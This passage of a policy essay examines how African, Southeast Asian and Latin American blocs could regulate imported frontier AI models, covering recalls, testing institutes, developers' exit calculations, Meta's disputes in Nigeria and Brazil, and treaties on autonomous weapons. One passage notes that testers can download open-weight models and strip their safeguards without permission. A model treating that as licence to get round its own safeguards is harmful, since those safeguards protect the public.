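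The same model might also summarise patients' notes in a German company's hospital records program. If the program sends the notes to the developer's servers, the recall would disable the summaries until the company found another model. If the company runs its own licensed copy, the summaries might continue. A Ghanaian official couldn't easily tell which model the program used, so the rule would also have to require sellers to name the model and version, and to tell customers when the model's home regulator acted against it. A hospital could write both requirements into its contract. The German company might claim it had changed the model enough to make it a new one, so the bloc would need a test for that, like the EU's threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original.

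A recall would be hardest to enforce once people had downloaded the model's weights. The developer would have to stop distributing the model, but copies would remain on other sites and private machines. The word "offered" would cover a Ghanaian cloud company that rented out the model or a start-up that sold a service built on it, but not a student who ran a copy alone. Officials could identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but retraining or compressing the model changes the code. The most practical rule would forbid hospitals, banks and ministries from running recalled models and make them responsible for checking whether the models they use have been recalled.

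Producing states now make few decisions that such a rule could copy. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would create a record of American refusals. But an American regulator probably would not test whether a model mistranslates a prescription into Hausa.

### Who would test the models

Somebody in the region would have to test for that kind of failure. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which 25 researchers and practitioners published in August 2025, proposes a five-point plan:

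1. Base AI safety policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to economic and social harm.
2. Create an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public, students and officials how AI works and what its risks are.
4. Build an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The proposed institute would test models made in Africa, study risks in the region and advise governments. The plan's only provision for frontier models is that the institute should try to obtain the advanced computing power needed to evaluate them. To support an import rule, the institute would have to prioritize foreign models.

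African governments have little existing AI safety work to build on. In an index that the plan cites, with data up to November 2023, only 11 of 41 African countries showed evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Some have probably done more since, but the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute in August 2025, and in July 2026 Orembo was still arguing for a regional one.

Kenya is the partial exception. It was the only African country in the index with evidence from government policy, government action and groups outside government. In August 2025 it was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the EU. The other members had their own safety institutes, while Kenya took part through its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, who represented it at the network's launch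 in the United States in November 2024.

Kenya's Communications Authority has since set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, calls the sandbox and the network membership encouraging first steps, but says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Membership doesn't give Kenya the right to examine any company's model. It might let Kenya ask other members for their findings and share them with its neighbours, though companies may have given members some of that information in confidence.

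Some tests need far fewer resources than others. An institute can check a hosted model's medical advice in Amharic with an ordinary paid account, Amharic-speaking doctors and an agreed set of questions with good answers. The plan's language tests could supply the questions. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon takes specialists, a lot of computing power and often a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can provide for a hosted model. Testers can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards without permission, but the largest still need hardware that few African laboratories have.

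A new institute could therefore begin with language and medical tests on the imported models that hospitals and schools already use, and use larger institutes' findings on cyberattacks and weapons. Health ministries could act on the test results straight away by refusing to buy a model that gave dangerous advice in their patients' languages.

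## What AI companies and their governments can do in return

A foreign developer that dislikes a regional rule can comply, leave, or stay and fight it. The choice depends mostly on how much it earns in the region and how much compliance costs. The developer's home government can respond to strict rules with tariffs, and many countries that import AI also rely on foreign companies for computing power and electricity.

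### The developer's calculation

Suppose a group of states requires outside testing of every AI model sold there. Let R be a developer's expected yearly profit from those states before compliance costs, L the yearly cost of offering a compliant version only in the region, and G the yearly cost of applying the rule worldwide. The developer leaves if R is smaller than both L and G. Otherwise it chooses the cheaper way to comply.

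These are invented figures, in millions of dollars a year:

| Situation | R | L | G | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small state with its own rule | 2 | 5 | 30 | Leave |
| Twenty such states with one shared rule | 40 | 8 | 30 | Sell a regional version |
| The same twenty, with a rule on how developers train models | 40 | 50 | 30 | Change the product worldwide |
| The training rule, after states with half the profit stay out | 20 | 50 | 30 | Leave |

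Pooling helps because much of L is a fixed cost. Testing a model takes about as much work for one country as for twenty, though extra languages add some. If each of the twenty states wrote a different rule, the developer would have to spend $5 million in each to earn $2 million, and would leave them all.

A bigger market makes the developer more likely to stay, but R doesn't affect the choice between L and G. A Brussels effect requires L to be larger than G, as in the third row, where a regional version would mean training a second model. States that only want to protect their own people don't need a worldwide change, so the outcome in the second row would satisfy them.

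The last row shows what could happen if an AI treaty, like the Bamako Convention, failed to attract Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

The calculation leaves out two reasons a developer might leave. It might give up a profitable region to discourage others from copying the rule, and it might keep some customers there who use a VPN. The calculation also leaves out the option to stay and ignore the rule, where the expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance that the state collects it. If the small state in the first row threatened a $10 million fine but had a one in ten chance of collecting it, the expected cost would be $1 million, and the developer would still expect a profit from staying and breaking the rule.

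### What importing markets are worth

Population is a poor guide to R. The African Union's planned trade area produces roughly $2,600 per person a year, so a $20-a-month subscription would take 9% of that. A developer could therefore have a large share of its users in Africa but earn very little of its revenue there. Free users can even reduce its profit for a while, because it pays for the computing power used to answer them.

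African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the world total, according to *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026). Canadian start-ups raised 0.8%, about 27 times as much, in a country with far fewer people. Funding reflects where investors expect to find new companies, so it is only indirect evidence about customers, but these figures suggest that few local firms could replace a foreign developer that left.

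Brazil has more to offer, with more than 200 million people and, as NDTV reported, more WhatsApp users than any country except India. What users write can also be valuable. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wanted to train its AI on Brazilians' public posts, which gave Brazil's regulator the option of withholding them.

### Meta's fines in Nigeria

Nigeria's dispute with Meta concerned privacy and advertising, but it shows how a large technology company responds to an African regulator. Three agencies demanded a total of $290.3 million, by BusinessDay's count:

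- The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta and WhatsApp $220 million in July 2024 for discriminatory and exploitative practices, after an investigation that lasted 38 months.
- The advertising regulator, ARCON, imposed a fine of 60 billion naira, about $37.5 million.
- The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) demanded $32.8 million in February 2025. It also ordered Meta to get users' express consent for targeted advertising and to stop sending their data abroad without approval.

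A tribunal upheld the largest fine on 25 April 2025 and added $35,000 in costs, according to the FCCPC (2025). Meta then warned in court papers that it might be "forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, Capital FM (2025) reported. Meta did not mention WhatsApp. Nigeria accused the company of running a publicity campaign to pressure the authorities, according to Semafor's *Nigeria accuses Meta of pressure campaign over threat to cut off apps* (2025). The FCCPC replied that leaving would not cancel Meta's obligations, and that India, South Korea, France and Australia had also fined the company without facing a similar threat, according to ICIR's *Quitting Nigeria does not absolve you of liability, FCCPC tells Meta*.

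The NDPC had said that its case affected more than 60 million Nigerians. All three demands together came to less than $5 for each of them, so leaving for good would have made sense only if Meta expected to earn very little from them. Meta stayed, and by mid-2026 it had escaped two of the three penalties.

The NDPC gave up first, signing a settlement on 30 October 2025 that a court adopted four days later. The agreement was not public until the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained it and reported on it in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026). The commission dropped the fine and set aside all its orders. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, paid the commission's lawyers and promised its "best endeavours" to keep improving data protection. The commission can't reopen the old breaches, though it can still punish new ones.

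Nigerian law already required most of what Meta promised. A spokesman for the commission defended the deal as a way of correcting breaches without relying on fines. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, saw no strong evidence that the deal had changed how Meta treats Nigerians' data, and said their privacy controls come from a global system shaped by stricter places such as Europe. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year data protection programme with Meta's support (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026), and a regulator may find it harder to punish a company that supports its work.

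On 18 June 2026, a federal court in Lagos voided the advertising fine, ruling that ARCON had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. The court also found too little evidence that Facebook's Nigerian company acted as Meta's agent (THISDAY, *ARCON vs. Facebook*, 2026). An AI law that requires a local representative would need to state explicitly that the representative is responsible for the foreign developer's conduct.

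The $220 million fine was the hardest for Meta to remove. In September 2026 the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

That month a Lagos judge also ruled that Meta can't rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them for advertising. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge ordered Meta to pay $100,000 and gave it eight weeks to comply. The ruling partly overlaps with the consent order that the NDPC abandoned, so Nigerian law could evidently still support a specific demand that the regulator had dropped.

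It is hard to tell how much Meta's threat to leave achieved. Meta had already taken the NDPC to court when it made the threat, and the commission settled on the day the court was due to rule, so it may have been as worried about losing the case as about Facebook leaving.

### Meta's AI tools in Brazil

Meta withdrew a product in Brazil. On 2 July 2024 the national data protection authority (ANPD) ordered the company to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* records the order.

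The ANPD objected that Meta had told European users about its new privacy policy by email and through its apps but had not notified Brazilians, and that a Brazilian who wanted to opt out had to go through eight steps to reach the form. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes these findings and reports that the ANPD confirmed its order on 10 July because Meta had given no dates for the fixes it proposed.

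A week later Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. The order concerned training data, so Meta went further than the authority required. Meta said the suspension would allow time to discuss the ANPD's questions, according to Verdict. It may have been a legal precaution or a way of showing Brazilians what they would lose under strict regulation.

On 30 August the ANPD let training resume after Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days in advance, make the opt-out form easier to reach, and open it to people who didn't use its platforms. The authority kept its ban on using data from anyone under 18. Meta launched its AI assistant in WhatsApp that October, according to a complaint summarised in an opinion by a commissioner of Brazil's competition authority, CADE (2026).

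Brazil got clearer commitments in two months than Nigeria's data protection agency got in more than two years. One likely reason is that the ANPD mostly asked for things Meta already did in Europe, so L was small. A rule stricter than Europe's would not have that advantage, because the developer would have to build something new. The ANPD could also offer Meta something it wanted in return for compliance, while a fine for past conduct mainly gives a company a reason to go to court. But Brazil is a richer market than Nigeria, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

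Meta responded differently in a later Brazilian case. In October 2025 it announced new terms barring other companies' AI chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses. CADE suspended the terms in January 2026, after two chatbot companies complained, and its tribunal upheld the suspension on 4 March. Meta then said it would let the chatbots in but charge $0.0625 for each message they sent, according to Digital Policy Alert. A conversation with 20 replies would have cost the chatbot's owner $1.25, which is a lot for a free service.

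In April CADE ruled that the charge broke its order and kept in place a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied fully. In June the European Commission told Meta to reopen WhatsApp to outside assistants (Jornal Económico, *Comissão Europeia obriga Meta a reabrir WhatsApp a assistentes de IA*, 2026). Brazil ordered access first, but the Commission had opened its own investigation in December 2025, before Brazil's order, so it probably didn't need the example. Like Meta, an AI developer could respond with a charge, passing the cost of regional tests on to customers in the region. A bloc that wants poorer users to keep access would have to decide in advance whether its rule limits such charges.

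### Pressure from Washington

The United States has opposed foreign rules on its technology companies more openly than China has. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Later that month, President Trump signed a memorandum in which he promised tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations unfairly burdened American companies.

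Tariffs can change a government's decision even when the company has little at stake. They fall on exporters of clothing, cocoa or electronics, who then have a reason to lobby against an AI rule that does not otherwise affect them.

The trade agreement that Malaysia and the United States signed in October 2025 put some of this pressure into writing. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia made commitments on digital trade, market access and labour standards in return for tariff relief. Another clause let Washington end the agreement if Malaysia entered an economic arrangement, for example with China, that undermined American interests (RANE, 2026). Washington could conceivably have used that clause against a regional AI agreement that favoured Chinese suppliers.

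The agreement, which Malaysia never ratified, is now in doubt. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs didn't authorise them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, declared the agreement null and void in March, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). But neither government had sent formal notice of termination by 19 March, and RANE called the agreement's legal status unclear.

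The ruling also weakened the tariff threat behind Indonesia's deal with Washington. In a July 2025 joint statement, Indonesia had agreed to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States.

Both countries blocked Grok in January 2026, while these deals were still in play, so the commitments didn't stop them from acting against an American AI product. But a licensing system for American models would be easier for Washington to describe as a trade barrier than a block over obscene images. The Supreme Court's ruling did not end the tariff threat, since Johari said the United States had already turned to another law that allows temporary tariffs.

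An African bloc would be vulnerable if its members negotiated separately with Washington. A tariff concession might persuade one large member to stay out of a common AI rule, which would make the remaining market less valuable to developers.

### Foreign computers, electricity and money

Okolo cites a UN Development Programme analysis that found only about 5% of African AI researchers have the computing power they need. The other 95% rely on shared or free services such as Google Colab, which lets users run code on Google's computers through a web browser. A developer that also runs a cloud service could therefore hurt a country's researchers by cutting off their access to computing, even if it kept its chatbot available there. There is no public sign that any company has threatened this over an AI rule, but governments that write one should consider the possibility.

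Chinese companies have a stronger position in infrastructure. They build data centres and also finance new electricity capacity in Africa. Estimates that Okolo cites put that capacity at ten times what American companies finance, spread over 15 countries compared with three. The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI in Africa in November 2025 and has agreed to put another $1 billion into a hub in Ghana. These sums are large for Africa, but private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Cai and Guan.

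Foreign governments also fund some regulatory work. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million for a programme in sub-Saharan Africa whose aims included helping at least ten countries draft AI laws. Okolo found few updates on it since, and the United States has closed its aid agency. In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni trace how EU law, US-China rivalry and international safety summits have also shaped African rules on AI and data.

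Governments depend most on AI companies for infrastructure before it is built, and may promise light regulation to attract a data centre. Once the data centre is built, the company can't easily move it, and the government can inspect, license or tax it. A bloc could protect its members before construction by agreeing on minimum conditions that none of them would trade away for an investment. Okolo advises governments to spread their contracts among suppliers from several regions. Cai and Guan want cooperation agreements to include clauses against lock-in, so that a country can change supplier.

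### Models that developers hold back

Strict rules would reduce access less than critics fear if developers were already keeping their most dangerous models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its ability to hack software. An African rule against the public release of untested models with that ability would not have reduced ordinary users' access, because Anthropic wasn't offering them the model.

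The harm could be greater for banks, hospitals and government security teams. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help them fix those weaknesses before attackers learn to use them. A developer that gives access to only a few organisations may pass over those in a region where it earns little and expects trouble with regulators. If attackers later get similar tools elsewhere, the organisations that missed out would be less prepared.

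A bloc could reduce this drawback by applying its strictest rule to public release and allowing supply to approved defenders. It would then need a body to vouch for those defenders, which a regional safety institute could also do. The American government might still block the supply, as its June order on Anthropic's models showed, so a bloc can't secure access to a hosted model by being lenient.

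### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models weaken an American developer's threat to leave. If the company withdrew, local firms could run a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, though perhaps a less capable one. The American company would also risk losing its customers permanently.

The same models would make a common rule harder to apply. A company that gives away a model's parameters earns nothing from the download, so R is close to zero and the company has little reason to pay for regional tests. If the rule covered only hosted services, American companies would pay for tests that their Chinese competitors avoided, and Washington could reasonably complain about unequal treatment.

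The fairer approach is to put the duty on whoever runs the model for other people, such as a cloud company, a bank or a hospital. But then an African start-up using an open-weight model would have to pay for tests that the developer would normally pay for if it hosted the model. A shared institute could reduce the burden by testing each widely used open-weight model once and publishing the results. They would stay valid longer than results for a hosted model, since a downloaded copy doesn't change unless someone modifies it.

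Members might disagree about whom to regulate most strictly. Governments that rely on Chinese companies for electricity and data centres have a reason to exempt Chinese models, and those that rely on American cloud services have a reason to exempt American ones. The bloc has some influence over the Chinese companies that rent out servers in Africa, because they could lose local income. It could require them to supply test results for the models they host, including models that other companies published for free.

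## What other regional blocs have done

The African Union is fairly typical in asking almost nothing of foreign AI developers. Southeast Asian governments have written more detailed guidance than Africa's, but it is voluntary, and Latin America has no common AI framework. Regional groups in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have all taken a stronger position on autonomous weapons, demanding a binding treaty that the main military powers don't want.

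### ASEAN's voluntary guides

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide mainly advises companies to estimate how likely an AI system is to harm people, and how badly, before deciding how much control a person should keep. For example, a doctor should approve each diagnosis that software suggests, while an online shop can let software recommend products by itself. The guide also advises companies to test their systems, keep records and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Officials had sent a draft to technology companies including Google, IBM and Meta for comment.

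The first guide dealt with traditional AI, so ministers added a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. It closely follows Singapore's framework for generative AI and covers nine areas, including incident reporting, outside testing, labels for AI-made content, and research on keeping AI systems under control. A developer that followed all of this would be doing much of what EU law requires. But the supplement mostly offers policy options to governments, with no threshold to single out the most capable models and no penalties.

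ASEAN leaders endorsed an AI safety network in 2025, through which members are to share research and expertise. The plan places no duties on developers, but it could still become useful. Singapore has a safety institute and already belongs to the international network of such institutes, so Southeast Asia would start with more testing skill than Africa has.

ASEAN governments decide for themselves whether to turn the bloc's guides into law, and some lack the staff to do it (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*). Individual members have been stricter than the bloc. Indonesia and Malaysia used their own laws on online content to block Grok in January 2026 and didn't need the guides.

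### A trade pact under the 2026 chair

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said the country would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. The main digital agreement of its year as chair was instead about trade. Economic ministers signed it in Manila on 14 November to make it easier to buy and sell online across borders (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*).

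President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in October that ASEAN's digital pact would guide the region on AI, according to CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026). Supporters hope the pact will double Southeast Asia's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030 and create a single digital market of 680 million consumers (Romero-Alcazar, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework to Double Southeast Asia's Market to $2T*, 2026).

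A single market would give ASEAN more to bargain with than an African bloc has. The region produces about $4 trillion a year, or nearly $6,000 per person, more than twice the per-person figure for Africa's planned trade area. A developer would therefore have more reason to meet a shared ASEAN rule than to leave. But a trade pact gives developers easier access to those consumers whether or not the members agree on a safety rule. Digital trade agreements also tend to limit what a government can demand of foreign suppliers, as the African protocol does with source code. ASEAN may find it harder to add conditions once companies are used to selling without them.

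Banks may agree on a common standard sooner than governments. In November the region's banking associations agreed to work towards a shared baseline for how banks govern AI, and planned a roadmap and twice-yearly workshops on digital scams (Magsaysay, 2026, *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework*). If the baseline required evidence of testing, banks could write that into their contracts with AI suppliers, and a foreign developer that wanted their business would have to provide it. Banks will probably care most about fraud, data leaks and faulty lending decisions, and they have less reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

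At that month's summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged ASEAN leaders to widen access to the benefits of AI (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*). The leaders also adopted a declaration seeking stronger safeguards against fake job offers, including online ones that lure workers into scam compounds, a common crime in Southeast Asia. Like the African ministers who condemned waste dumping in 1988, the ASEAN leaders found it easier to agree on a harm they had already seen than on one that researchers predict.

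### Latin America

Latin American governments have no shared AI strategy or guide. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues compared the region with the African Union. They surveyed and interviewed experts about AI risks that could cause severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harm. They find that the lack of a framework, political uncertainty, fragmented institutions, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology companies slow the region's governments in aligning their policies. Africa has much the same problems but still produced a strategy, probably partly because it has a permanent Commission able to draft one. Latin America has several overlapping organisations, none with a comparable role.

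Ebner and colleagues think a binding regional agreement is unlikely in the near future. They suggest beginning with two modest steps:

- *A shared list of risks.* Governments would agree on what to call different kinds of AI harm, so that a regulator in Peru could tell whether a case in Chile was the same problem.
- *Incident reporting.* Governments would tell each other when an AI system causes harm or nearly does.

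They judged these steps feasible because no one would have to reveal sensitive technical details or share computing power. The steps are also cheap, and a later treaty could use the same definitions. But a voluntary exchange between governments covers only what happened inside those countries after the model was in use. To get the results of a developer's own tests, a government would need a legal duty or a contract requiring the developer to share them.

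Of the groups they were asked about, the experts trusted companies least, because of the profit motive and a lack of openness. They trusted researchers and campaign groups most, but thought these had too little power to affect decisions. Ebner and colleagues therefore want informal talks that include people from outside government. They also want companies to send the engineers who build the models, not only policy staff. Survey answers are better evidence of what experts worry about than of what governments will do. But the experts' main explanation for slow progress was that politicians don't treat AI risk as a priority, and that fits what has happened in the region.

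Brazil is the Latin American country most likely to pass a strict AI law. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that grades AI systems by risk, as the EU does, covers general-purpose models, and allows fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's revenue per breach. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, set up a special committee on the bill in 2025. A Brazilian law might influence neighbouring countries more than a regional declaration would, because developers already take Brazil's regulators seriously, as Meta's dealings with them showed. Smaller countries could copy the text and expect companies to have a compliant product ready. The rules would then spread through the region without a bloc having to agree on them.

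### The Arab League and BRICS

The Arab League, with 22 members, has a common AI strategy and an ethics charter, neither of which is a treaty. Ten of its members also belong to the African Union, so governments such as Egypt's and Tunisia's now have two sets of non-binding regional advice. The League is also an unlikely source of strict import rules, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are spending heavily to become AI suppliers themselves.

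BRICS, which is not a regional bloc, began as a group of four large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India and China) and has since admitted others, including South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. In a statement on AI governance issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders said that the UN should be at the centre of global rules and that developing countries need fair access to the technology. They set no safety requirements for models. China makes many of the models that other members import, so BRICS is unlikely to agree on a rule stricter than Chinese law.

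### Regional demands on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by processing data from its sensors, without a person choosing each target. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. India, Russia and the United States resisted calls for a new treaty. Regional groups then began to issue demands of their own:

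| Text | Who agreed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué, February 2023 | More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states | Urgent talks on a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations |
| CARICOM Declaration, September 2023 | Caribbean Community states | A binding treaty that bans weapons beyond meaningful human control and weapons aimed at people, and regulates others |
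| Freetown Communiqué, April 2024 | Representatives of ECOWAS members in West Africa | Urgent talks on a binding treaty, and a common West African position |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | All 128 parties to the CCW | An international instrument within two years, with its legal force undecided |

Costa Rica hosted the Belén meeting, the first between governments of one region on autonomous weapons. The Latin American and Caribbean governments there wanted new law. Richer countries had taken a different approach eight days earlier, when the United States proposed non-binding guidelines on military AI and the Netherlands issued a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed. Both left countries free to keep developing autonomous weapons under existing law, according to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham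 of Human Rights Watch.

The Caribbean governments went furthest. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, they wanted to prohibit weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". This would rule out machines that target soldiers as well as those that target civilians. The governments also worried that criminals and terrorists would acquire such weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, helped organise the conference and had worked for this result, but the declaration's wording supports the coalition's account.

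In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), West African representatives gave a regional reason for the same demand. Badly regulated arms trafficking had already worsened their conflicts, and they feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and sell to armed groups. Like African states' argument about waste, this was an importer's argument: they expected to suffer from a dangerous product made elsewhere that they could not keep out alone.

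These blocs demand stricter rules for autonomous weapons than for chatbots, partly because few of their governments make such weapons or expect to earn money from them, so they would lose little from a ban. Their support for a ban may weaken as the weapons get cheaper, because some West African armies already buy armed drones and might come to want more autonomous ones.

Rules for frontier AI and for weapons are also beginning to overlap. Early in 2026 the US military pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms of use, which forbid fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) recounts that the company refused and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then announced its own deal with the military. Under the reported wording, its AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department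 policy requires human control. Without a treaty requiring human control, this promise depends heavily on the military's own policy. It would automatically become stricter if the United States accepted such a treaty.

### The Geneva decision

In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Ministers and diplomats then had to decide at a November conference whether to start treaty negotiations.

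On 21 November, the parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate". The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. Thoni expects the new text to distinguish weapons that international law already forbids from those it allows under conditions.

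Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding treaty within a year. Russia stalled from the first day. The United States looked for wording that everyone could accept but proposed taking five years. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran expressed support for new rules or openness to them. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair because several countries that hadn't joined the CCW were shut out of the talks.

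The campaigners called the result watered down. It is weaker than all three regional texts, which called for a binding treaty and, in two cases, for urgent talks to write one. But the decision is still progress, because the parties had talked for more than a decade without agreeing to write any rules. How much progress depends on the text they produce by late 2028.

### How much the regional statements contributed

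The regional statements influenced each other. The West African representatives cited both the Belén and the Caribbean texts, and Nigeria, the largest ECOWAS member, had sent observers to the Belén meeting. A regional director of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Caribbean meeting that the Organization of American States and two Central American bodies had also taken up the subject that year.

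They also brought in governments that the Geneva talks had left out. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* says the Belén meeting included Caribbean states that had no seat at the CCW, and that it made political work outside Geneva seem normal. Article 36 is a British campaign group and was hoping for this outcome, but the UN General Assembly did pass its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

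However, the demand for a treaty predated the regional texts. The 125 states of the Non-Aligned Movement had backed one before Belén, and the African Group had called for binding prohibitions and regulations in the Geneva talks in 2021, a call cited in the ECOWAS communiqué. The regional statements put an existing majority on record, region by region. As with the Bamako Convention and the global waste ban, the same campaign produced both the regional texts and the pressure in Geneva.

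The best evidence that regional groups matter comes from March 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Varella reports that the total passed 70 during one week of talks in March, after a group of African states and others joined. An African bloc acting together could therefore raise the total quickly.

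The numbers had a limited effect because the CCW decides by consensus, which lets one government block the rest. Russia therefore never faced the threat of losing a vote, which had helped move the exporting countries at the Basel talks in 1994. Resolutions on autonomous weapons do pass easily in the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The 2025 resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and 163 states supported the next, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

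Supporters had a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the draft. The margin is only one state, and some of the 66 may not want a conference that Russia and the United States boycott. The route is still open if the next two years produce nothing, and each regional group that joins makes it more credible.

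None of the three groups wrote a regional treaty binding its own members, as African states did with waste. Latin American states did so for nuclear weapons in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans them from the region. One of its protocols commits outside nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, and all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified it by 1979. The Bamako Convention, the African waste treaty, has no comparable protocol.

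A regional AI treaty could copy the design by adding a protocol for the states where developers are based. The protocol might commit those states to pass on safety recalls or to require companies to respect a regional ban. The United States would give up more by limiting its own companies' sales than the nuclear powers gave up by signing, since most of them had no plans to attack Latin America. A narrow promise to share recalls would be easier to get than a promise to stop exports.

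### What the UN Global Dialogue can and can't decide

Poorer regions have enough votes in the UN General Assembly to pass almost any resolution, including one on autonomous weapons. Africa has 54 of the 193 seats, Latin America and the Caribbean have 33, ASEAN has 11, and Arab League members outside Africa have another 11. The total is 109, more than half.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution setting up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every government has a seat, and a scientific panel to report on AI's risks and effects. The World Internet Conference lists the resolution among the UN's main steps towards global AI governance. After July's meeting in Geneva, the Dialogue will next meet in New York in 2027.

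The seats give their holders less power than they seem to. The dialogue's co-chairs summarize the debate instead of putting a negotiated text to a vote. The dialogue can't adopt a treaty, require a company to hand over a model for testing, or fine anyone. It also covers only civilian AI, which excludes weapons, the one subject on which regional groups have agreed on strict rules.

A bloc can still use it to find allies. If African governments brought a single demand, such as notice before a developer releases a highly capable model in their countries, they could learn which Latin American and Asian governments would support it. They could then put the demand in a General Assembly resolution, where their votes count. South Africa's proposal in September for a global framework suggests some governments already think this way. The African Union has until the second dialogue to finish its common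 position.

A majority in the UN General Assembly can also open treaty talks without the consent of powerful states. It did this for nuclear weapons, and in July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning them. No nuclear-armed state has joined. A frontier AI treaty passed over American and Chinese objections would have the same weakness, and it would bind the states that import AI much as the Bamako Convention binds African states.
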